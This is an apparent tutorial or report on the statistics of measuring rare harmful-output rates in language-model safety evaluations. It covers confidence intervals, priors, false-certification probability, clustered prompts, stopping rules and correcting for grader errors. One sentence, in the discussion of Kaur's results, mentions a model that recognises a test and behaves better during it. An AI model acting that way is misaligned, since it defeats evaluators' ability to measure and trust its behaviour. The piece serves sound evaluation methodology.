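The observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

Most introductory courses teach a margin of error based on a normal approximation. The interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the sample size.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
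|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.024% to 0.72% | −0.08% to 0.48% |
| 5 | 0.16% to 1.16% | 0.06% to 0.94% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |

With no failures, the normal approximation gives a margin of zero, as if the team had proved that the model never fails. With one failure, its interval includes negative rates, and its upper limit of 0.30% is lower than the exact limit after no failures. The approximation is inaccurate here because it assumes that errors are symmetrical. When a test is expected to contain only one or two failures, the count can rise much further above the expected number than it can fall below it.

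The normal interval can be unreliable even with moderately large samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the 95% interval contains a true failure rate of 0.5%. It does so for 94.5% of samples of size 591 but only 79.2% of samples of size 592, because at 592 the interval for a sample with exactly one failure ends just below 0.5%. The interval is less reliable still at lower rates. If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, 99% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no failures and produce the interval "0% to 0%", so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 1% of the time.

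The bootstrap, another popular method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If those results contain no failures, neither will the new samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of small AI evaluations with yes-or-no outcomes, in which the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time on average and 16.6% of the time in the worst case. The figures for the Wilson interval were 95.3% and 90.8%. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the margin from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when no failures are observed.

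*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a release decision, the exact interval is probably the better choice, since it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is. The extra width hardly matters here. After one failure in 1,000 tests, the exact and Wilson intervals both have an upper limit of 0.56%.

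### Adding a prior

The intervals above use only the test result. A team often knows something about earlier models too, and can combine that knowledge with the test using Bayes' theorem. It needs a prior, which it can get from past measurements or by asking experts. The most convenient prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). It carries about as much information as having already seen a failures in a + b tests. After k failures in n new tests, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

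(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The table shows the results for four priors after no failures in 1,000 tests.

| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after the test | 95% upper bound after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.1, 999.9) | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.029% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.010% | 0.009% | 0.027% |

Statisticians use the uniform and Jeffreys priors when they want to assume as little as possible, but after a test with no failures, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound more than a third lower than the uniform prior does. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that both priors are unrealistic for rare events because they put half their weight on rates above 50%. A developer using either one would be assuming an even chance that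 its chatbot gives instructions for a crime in most of its answers.

The Beta(1, 9999) prior is more realistic for a rare failure, but the test barely changes it. The mean falls from 0.010% to 0.009%, because the prior counts as 10,000 tests and the team has added only 1,000. The prior is still fairly wide, with 90% of its weight between 0.0005% and 0.030%, a sixtyfold range. But a team that held it would have given a clean test a 91% probability beforehand, so the result taught the team little. One failure in the 1,000 tests would have raised the mean to 0.018%, still far below the observed rate of 0.1%.

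The team's estimate of 0.009% is therefore nearly all judgement. That can be reasonable if the judgement comes from millions of answers by a similar model. But by using a prior worth 10,000 tests, the team assumes that this experience is as informative as 10,000 tests of the new model, and they should have to defend that assumption. The Beta(0.1, 999.9) prior has the same mean but counts as only 1,000 tests, so the same clean result halves its mean.

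A report should give the test result and the combined estimate separately. For example, it could state: "We found no failures in 1,000 tests, which gives an upper bound of 0.30%. Our estimate of 0.009% relies mainly on our experience with the previous model, which we counted as 10,000 tests." A reader who doubts the evidence from the previous model can then use the 0.30% bound instead. The report could also show how the estimate would change if that evidence counted for a tenth as much. Publishing only the 0.009% figure and describing it as "based on 1,000 tests" would be misleading.

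Reporting only the most cautious figure can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for metabolic disorders in which about 13,000 newborns had correctly tested negative before the first positive, the daughter of one of the researchers. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023%. If that bound was used as the actual rate, the baby had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, which affects one child in 250,000. The researchers instead took a prior based on expert advice, updated it with the 13,000 negative results and used the mean of the posterior, about 0.007%, which gave a chance of about 5%. The cautious bound on the test's error rate had made the disorder look less likely. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole posterior distribution, so that readers can use the figure their decision requires.

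### False certification

The rule of three gives the range of failure rates that are still plausible after a test with no failures. A team planning a test can instead calculate how often a model with a given failure rate would pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the false-certification probability. For a failure rate p and a test of n prompts, it is (1 − p)^n. Public sets of harmful prompts are fairly small, so the probability is often high. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, AdvBench has 520, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

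| True failure rate | Passes 313 prompts | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would have a 73% chance of getting through a 313-prompt test with no failures. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains.

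The 73% is the probability that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes the 313-prompt test, not the probability that a model which passes is unsafe. Suppose 10 models in 100 have that failure rate and the other 90 never fail. About 97 models will pass, and about 7 of those will be unsafe. That share depends on the mix of models, so a team needs a prior to turn a false-certification probability into a probability about a particular model.

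### When a clean test outweighs a failure

Kaur also asks how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or, if a safety measure worked, 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other. For a clean test of n prompts, with a higher rate p and a lower rate of p/2, it is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

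A test of 520 prompts with no failures is nearly 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally probable should now put the chance of the higher one at about 7%. If the two rates were 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result would be only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and the chance of the higher one would fall only from 50% to about 44%.

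For exactly one failure in n tests, the ratio is

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The table gives both results for 520 prompts, expressed as the factor by which they favour one rate over the other.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 in favour of 0.5% | 6.8 in favour of 0.5% |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.7 in favour of 0.1% | 1.2 in favour of 0.2% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 in favour of 0.05% | 1.5 in favour of 0.1% |
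| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 in favour of 0.005% | 1.95 in favour of 0.01% |

Kaur uses this comparison to argue against dismissing clean tests. With 520 prompts, a clean test is stronger evidence than one failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below that.

The claim is correct but easy to misread, because at high rates the two results don't conflict. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so seeing only one failure suggests that the true rate is lower. As Kaur notes, one failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. The two results therefore conflict, with the clean test as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. One reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean tests could disprove.

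A team can also use the likelihood ratio to work out how large a test it needs. Suppose a regulator thinks the two rates equally probable and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It should then require a clean test to favour the lower rate by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what a developer could afford, which would make this kind of test impractical for much rarer failures.

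These results assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the rule for labelling an answer as harmful stays the same. Kaur compares only two possible rates, one half the other, although the true rate could be neither. The rates are assumed, not measured on particular models with these sets. They also apply only to the prompts in the test. Kaur acknowledges that a test with no failures places no limit on failures in real use unless something links the test prompts to the inputs in real use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would break that link.

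Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which shares its name with a company that sells security testing. Kaur also argues that skilled attackers who adapt their methods can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. The affiliation matters more for this argument than for the arithmetic, which anyone can check. The figures supporting the argument are illustrative, as Kaur says.

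### Repeated samples from the same prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a team can get 1,000 answers by sampling 50 from each of 20 prompts. Those answers contain much less information than answers to 1,000 different prompts. If a model handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again, so the team learns little from the repeats about prompts it didn't try.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0 means the answers are independent, and 1 means they always agree. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The effective sample size is then 1,000/10.8, or about 93 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.2% instead of 0.30%.

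This is only a rough correction, because the design effect measures how much an average varies, not the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends calculating the bound with a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread matches the correlation. The upper bound is the average failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures on any prompt. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 clean answers with a correlation of 0.2.

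| Design | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 200 prompts, 5 answers each | 556 | 0.54% | 0.42% |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 357 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 20 prompts, 50 answers each | 93 | 3.2% | 1.4% |

For 20 prompts, the rough correction gives a bound more than twice as high as the beta-binomial model's. Even so, the model's bound of 1.4% is almost five times the 0.30% that a team would report if it ignored the repetition. When new prompts are easy to get, adding prompts is better than taking more answers from the same ones.

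The team can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because every answer is the same. They have to take ρ from earlier tests or from a similar behaviour that did produce failures, and should show the bound for several values of ρ. Adjusting the normal approximation for clusters doesn't help, because its margin of error is still zero when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that these adjusted intervals also performed poorly on small sets of clustered questions.

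Results on different prompts can also be correlated, for example when a developer writes 25 variations on one template. With a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, so a set of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Published results don't always give enough detail for these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response would be more useful to publish, because users receive individual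 responses.

### Deciding when to stop

The 95% confidence also depends on how the team decides when to stop testing. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, which is the chance of error that the upper bound allows. If the team blames a failed test on bad luck, runs another 1,000 and reports only the first clean batch, the chance of getting a clean batch within ten attempts is about 40%.

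Keeping all the results reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the team wants an upper bound of 0.3% and will keep testing until it gets one. It can stop after about 1,000 tests with no failures, 1,580 with one, 2,100 with two or 2,580 with three. A model whose true rate is 0.3% has about an 11% chance of reaching one of these stopping points, although each bound alone has a 5% chance of error.

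Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show how much an interval can change during a test. They repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a single prompt and recalculated a 99% exact interval as the answers came in. At a low randomness setting, they saw no harmful answers. At a higher setting they saw four, and the interval's limits jumped. A team that can stop testing whenever it likes may stop just before such a jump.

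The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and report every result. A team that wants the option of extending the test once can use 97.5% confidence at both points, which keeps the total chance of error at 5% or less. The upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests with no failures is then 0.37%, a small increase from the 0.30% given by 95% confidence. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, provided the team chose its prior beforehand and includes all the data, including any bad batches.

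If the developer changes the model after a failure, the developer can start a new count, because the changed model is a different model. The new test needs new prompts, because the change may have corrected only the answers to the prompts that failed.

### Testing many behaviours at once

A team usually checks the same answers for many kinds of misbehaviour. If it checks for 20 and finds none in 1,000 answers, it can report a 95% upper bound of 0.30% for any one of them chosen in advance, but it can't be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below 0.30%. If each rate were 0.30% and the behaviours were independent, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one would not appear in the sample.

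To cover all M behaviours together, the team can divide the 5% error equally among them. This changes the rule of three to

upper bound ≈ ln(M / 0.05) / n

For 20 behaviours and 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.60% for each behaviour. It rises slowly as the list gets longer, reaching about 0.99% for 1,000 behaviours. A team can also use the formula to choose a sample size. With a list of 20 behaviours, it needs about 6,000 answers to be 95% confident of seeing every listed behaviour that occurs in at least 0.1% of answers.

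Suppose 15 of the 20 behaviours appear in the test. Setting M to 5, because only five are still unseen, would lower the bound to 0.46%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities*, warn that this breaks the 95% guarantee, because the team is using the results to decide which behaviours to count. They derive other bounds that use the observed counts and stay valid, at least in large samples. These can be much lower than the simple formula's bound when most behaviours have appeared.

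The total failure rate needs no such correction. If 1,000 answers contain no misbehaviour of any kind, the upper bound on the combined rate of all 20 kinds is 0.30%. Adding up 20 separate bounds of 0.30% would give 6%, 20 times as high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Counting the combined event directly is better when the data allow it.

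None of this covers misbehaviour that isn't on the list. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible behaviours is unlimited, no useful bound chosen before seeing the data can hold in every case. They offer a bound that uses the observed counts and assumes that the rates of all the behaviours add up to a finite total. Using this bound still requires someone to recognise a new behaviour when it appears, and a grader that checks only for the 20 listed kinds would miss it.

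## Correcting for mistakes by the grader

The intervals and upper bounds in the previous section assume that every answer is labelled correctly. Developers rarely have enough staff to read hundreds of thousands of answers, so the grader is usually another language model. It flags some harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

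### Nine real failures in 109 flags

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and 10 of them are real failures. The grader's recall is 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless responses. A team that counted all 109 flags as failures would report a rate of 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

This grader labels 99.9% of responses correctly, so the team may see no reason to doubt its flags. That would be base-rate neglect, the mistake people make about positive cancer tests, because only 8% of the flags are real. In general,

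measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The table applies this formula to the same grader at other true rates.

| Real failures per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are real | Measured rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 190 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 109 | 8% | 10.9 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% | 101 |

In the top row the two kinds of mistake happen to almost cancel, since the grader misses 100 failures and wrongly flags 99 harmless responses. The last two rows are more worrying, because if a developer reduced its model's failures from 10 to 1, the flags would fall only from 109 to 101. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the developer would be unlikely to notice the improvement.

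*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It shows that the false-positive rate matters far more than recall when violations are rare. The number of missed failures can't exceed the number of real ones, so lowering recall from 90% to 50% lowers the measured rate by only 40% of the true rate. But false positives can far outnumber real failures, and in the last row they do so by a hundred to one.

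### The same error in surveys

Researchers who study gun use met this problem long before anyone used language models as graders. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) compares two estimates of how often Americans use a gun in self-defence. The estimate based on the National Crime Victimization Survey was about 116,000 times a year, while the estimate from a survey by Kleck and Gertz was about 2.5 million, more than 20 times as high.

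David Hemenway argued in 1997 that false positives could explain such large figures. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, he used epidemiological theory to show why surveys can greatly overestimate rare events, then checked the claim of millions of uses against other evidence and found it invalid. The United States had roughly 190 million adults at the time, so if nobody used a gun twice, 2.5 million uses would involve about 1.3% of adults, and 116,000 would involve about 0.06%. If the true figure were 116,000, about 13 false "yes" answers per 1,000 people would produce an estimate of 2.5 million.

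False "no" answers couldn't balance the false "yes" answers. At a true rate of 0.06%, fewer than one person in 1,000 has a real gun use to hide, while more than 999 could wrongly report one. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses a later national telephone survey, points out that a few false reports can cause a substantial overestimate even if everyone with a real gun use conceals it. In the formula, that means a recall of zero, which makes the measured rate almost equal to the false-positive rate.

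False answers could therefore account for most of the 2.5 million, though this arithmetic doesn't prove that they do. Defenders of the larger figure have objected that people are unlikely to invent an act that may have been illegal. Unlike the survey researchers, a safety team can read the flagged responses and see which ones are real failures.

### Solving for the true rate

A team that knows the grader's error rates can rearrange the formula:

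true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive medical tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave this correction for it. In the example, (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives 0.01%, the right answer.

But the correction subtracts one number from another that is almost the same size, so a small error in either can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the team had people check 2,000 harmless responses and found that the grader had wrongly flagged two. That gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.1%, which happens to be correct, but the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 0.36%.

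| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.012% (lower limit) | 0.108% |
| 0.05% | 0.066% |
| 0.1% | 0.010% |
| 0.36% (upper limit) | −0.28% |

After checking 2,000 responses, the team therefore still can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from one 11 times the true value. A failure rate can't be negative, and when the correction produces a negative one, Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that the result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. When failures are rare, a negative result can also occur by chance. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, the grader would flag fewer than 100 responses about 18% of the time, making the corrected rate negative.

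Checking more harmless responses makes the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise, but slowly. People would have to check about 400,000 of them to reduce the estimate's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) to half the true failure rate.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate, monitor the grader's error rates, and apply the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate. A grader would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% to stay within their rule of thumb at a true rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

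The measured false-positive rate also depends on which responses are checked. Suppose traffic is 95% small talk and 5% questions about medicines, and a grader wrongly flags 0.05% of the small talk and 2% of the questions. A check on small talk alone would give a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but the rate across all traffic is about 0.15%. Pinterest avoids this by having human reviewers label a random part of the same random sample that it uses for the measurement. It draws that sample each day with known probabilities, which are higher for widely viewed and risky-looking content, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

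Grading errors push a low rate upwards, so Dobi and colleagues check a sudden rise before accepting it as real. They run the grader again on the same items and send policy experts the flags that contribute most to the rise.

### Reading every flag

In the example, someone who reads the 109 flagged responses will find the nine real failures. The rate of confirmed failures is 9 per 100,000, with an exact interval of about 4 to 17. This rate is slightly too low because the grader missed one failure, but dividing it by the grader's recall of 90% gives 10 per 100,000.

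If there are too many flags to read, the team can read a random sample. Ten million responses would produce about 10,900 flags. In a sample of 500, about 41 (8.2%) would be real failures. Multiplying 8.2% by the measured rate of 0.109% gives about 9 confirmed failures per 100,000 responses, with an interval of roughly 6 to 12.

The readers will make mistakes too, partly because the flagged responses are harder to judge than average. Experts at Pinterest typically find that their grader's false positives are close to what the policy forbids. If a reader wrongly confirmed 5 of the 100 false alarms, the count would rise from 9 to 14. On Pinterest's two test sets, a majority vote of three human reviewers had recall about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer's and a false-positive rate one to two points lower. Having three people read 109 responses is little work compared with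 checking 400,000.

A team that plans to read every case the grader flags can accept more false positives in exchange for higher recall, since the readers will remove most of them. Pinterest instead tunes its grader to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable, which makes sense because it normally publishes its figure without correcting for the grader's mistakes.

### Auditing the unflagged responses

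To find failures that the grader missed, a team can have people read a random sample of the responses it passed. Reading the flagged responses can't reveal these failures.

When failures are rare, such an audit is unlikely to find any that the grader missed. The 99,891 unflagged responses in the example contain one failure, and an audit of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it. If the audit finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is 0.30%, or about 300 responses. The audit therefore can't confirm that the grader's recall is 90%.

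Auditing a random sample of responses can reveal a serious fault in the grader. If the grader overlooks a kind of failure that occurs in 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. A team can also audit a larger share of the responses where the grader was unsure, provided that it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### A second grader

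Another way to reduce false alarms is to count only the responses that two graders both flag. If both have the error rates in the example and their mistakes are independent, they will both flag about 8 of the 10 real failures and an average of only 0.1 harmless responses. But two language models may well flag the same harmless responses. If the second grader repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 remain, and they still outnumber the real failures.

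Dobi and colleagues tested a majority vote of three model labels on two kinds of policy violation. For one kind, two individual models tied for the lowest false-positive rate, and the vote matched that rate with higher recall than either. The gains were useful but modest, and these graders still seem far from the accuracy that rare failures require. The vote's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's own rate must have been at least 2.7% on that test set, though the set may well have contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

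Two graders can also help to estimate how many failures both missed. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read 80 conversations with a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, with 8 in common. The second person found 8 of the first person's 15, or 53%. If the second person also found 53% of all the defective conversations, the total is about 9 / 0.53, or 17. Together they found 16, so they probably missed about one.

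This estimate requires the two graders to miss failures independently. If there are ten obvious failures that both always catch and ten subtle ones that both always miss, the formula will give a total of ten, half the real number. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty, because they usually confirm a disease only in people with at least one positive test. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, Walter considers this problem for patients who have taken two initial tests.

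### Combining human and model labels

Several statistical methods combine a small random sample that people have labelled with a much larger set that only the grader has labelled. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's estimate of the failure rate on the large set and subtracts the grader's average error on the small sample. If the small sample contains 2,000 responses, one more or one fewer false alarm in it changes the result by 0.05 percentage points, which is five times the true rate in the example.

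A refinement called PPI++ starts with the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it using the grader's labels, by an amount that depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. They also prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the grader is imperfect. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference, but the lowest true rate they simulated was 10%.

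The table uses their variance formulas for the example, where the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the grader has labelled 100,000 responses. The first and last rows assume the team already knows the grader's recall.

| Method | What people read | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2,000 random responses | 79 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,000 random responses | 72 |
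| Human labels alone | 2,000 random responses | 22.4 |
| PPI++ | 2,000 random responses | 21.5 |
| Confirmed flags divided by recall | 109 flagged responses | 3.3 |

The large-sample formulas are only rough here, because 2,000 random responses have an 82% chance of containing no failures, but the differences are still large. Adding 100,000 model labels to 2,000 human ones improves precision about as much as having people read another 160 responses. If the failure rate were 10%, the same model labels would improve precision about as much as 12,600 more human labels. When failures are rare, it is far more useful for people to check the responses the model flags than to read a random sample.

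Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to improve estimates from a small human-graded sample by restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range calculated from that sample. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% on real data. A version that estimated the grader's error rates separately at different levels of confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. Both improvements are small compared with an elevenfold overestimate. The paper also shows that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false-positive rate biases the estimate far more than an equal mistake about recall, about 10,000 times as much when the true rate is 0.01%.

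### When the grader flags nothing

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordering chatbot for a coffee brand in Singapore, using an automated check that could fail a conversation. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, but a human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate without independent human data.

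That conclusion is right when the recall is unknown, but a team with good evidence about recall can still calculate an upper bound. If the check flags none of n responses, the rule of three, adjusted for recall, gives a bound of 3 / (n × recall). For n = 100, the bound is 3.3% if recall is 90% and 15% if recall is 20%. As recall approaches zero, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. In this batch the check had caught none of the 23 known defects, so it provided essentially no reassurance.

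The automated check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation, but the check ignored its grades. In a corpus of 220 conversations, the grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the check failed none of them. The zero resulted from how the developers had connected the parts, so it is little evidence of how well language models grade. A team can test for this kind of fault by putting a few known failures through the whole process and seeing whether they appear in the final count.

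### Obvious and subtle failures

Every estimate that divides by recall depends on how recall was measured. Teams usually measure it on failures they already know about, which tend to be the ones that were easy to notice. If the same grader found those failures, its recall on them will be close to 100% by construction.

Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering chatbot's grader did worse on defects that took more context to detect. The grader was moderately good at catching an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, which are visible in a single message. It seldom caught items that the chatbot had wrongly added to the cart, and it almost never flagged cases where the chatbot lost track of which order the customer was confirming. In one test scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the chatbot to confirm anyway. A grader that judges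 only the final reply can't determine whether the cart contains dairy.

These ratings come from a single product, and the test conversations included many complicated orders by design. In another batch, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval of 6% to 55%. That figure can't be used directly in the correction formula, because it is the share of problem types caught, and the formula uses the share of individual failures caught.

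Overall recall is an average across kinds of failure, so it changes when the mix of failures changes. Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones. On a test set in which 90% of the failures are obvious, its recall is 87.5%. If the developer then trains the model to avoid the obvious failures, and 80% of those that remain are subtle, recall drops to 35% although the grader hasn't changed. From nine confirmed failures, a team should then estimate about 26 in total, but would estimate only about 10 if it still used the old recall.

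Measuring recall separately for subtle failures would avoid this error, but few teams will have many examples to measure it on. If a team knows of five subtle failures and the grader flags one of them, the exact interval for its recall is about 0.5% to 72%. With nine confirmed subtle failures, the true total could then be anywhere from 13 to nearly 1,800.

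## Measuring rates too low to count directly

If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, a team needs about 10 million responses to measure that rate to within 10%. The precision depends on how many failures the sample contains. When failures are independent, the standard error, as a share of the rate itself, is roughly

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes 100 failures, however many responses it takes to find them.

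| Relative error | Failures needed | Responses at 1 in 1,000 | Responses at 1 in 100,000 | Responses at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 40 million |
| 20% | 25 | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| 10% | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

If failures occur in 1 in 100,000 responses, the team would need about 38 million responses to be 95% confident that its estimate is within 10% of the true rate. It may not need that much precision, since four failures are enough to tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. But finding four would still take about 400,000 responses on average, which is a lot to generate and grade for every behaviour on a list, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

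Statisticians in engineering and physics have long had methods that use fewer samples on harmless cases, and in 2026 several research groups adapted them to language models. Their results are hard to compare because the groups measured different probabilities.

### Random inputs and random answers

Whether a model fails depends on the input and on which answer the model happens to produce. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that the model fails when it answers that input once. The failure rate in use is the average of this probability over all the inputs users send.

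Suppose model A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. Both have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Sampling millions of answers to a single prompt would reveal model A's rate, but would almost certainly find no failures in model B. Finding model B's failures requires trying different prompts.

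### Sampling risky requests more heavily

In stratified sampling, a team divides the traffic into parts, samples each part separately and weights the results by each part's share of the traffic. To pick out risky prompts, the team could use a filter that reads only the prompts and takes little compute. It can then find the shares by running the filter on many past prompts, without having the new model answer them.

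Suppose the filter marks 1% of traffic as risky, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 risky prompts and 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest. The team draws 10,000 prompts from each group.

| Part of traffic | Share | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 responses overall | Expected failures in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| The rest | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

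If 1% of prompts are risky and a team finds 10 failures in 10,000 responses to them, it can estimate that risky prompts cause 1% × 10/10,000, or 1 failure per 100,000 responses overall. The exact 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 failures per 100,000. Plain sampling would need about a million responses to find 10 such failures.

The 10,000 draws from the rest of the traffic contained no failures, but by the rule of three this shows only that the failure rate there is below 0.03%, or 30 per 100,000. That limit is thirty times the estimated contribution of risky prompts, so the team can estimate that contribution but can't conclude that the total is anywhere near 1 per 100,000. There was also a 1% chance that one of the 10,000 ordinary draws would fail, which would have raised the estimate to about 11 per 100,000, ten times the true rate.

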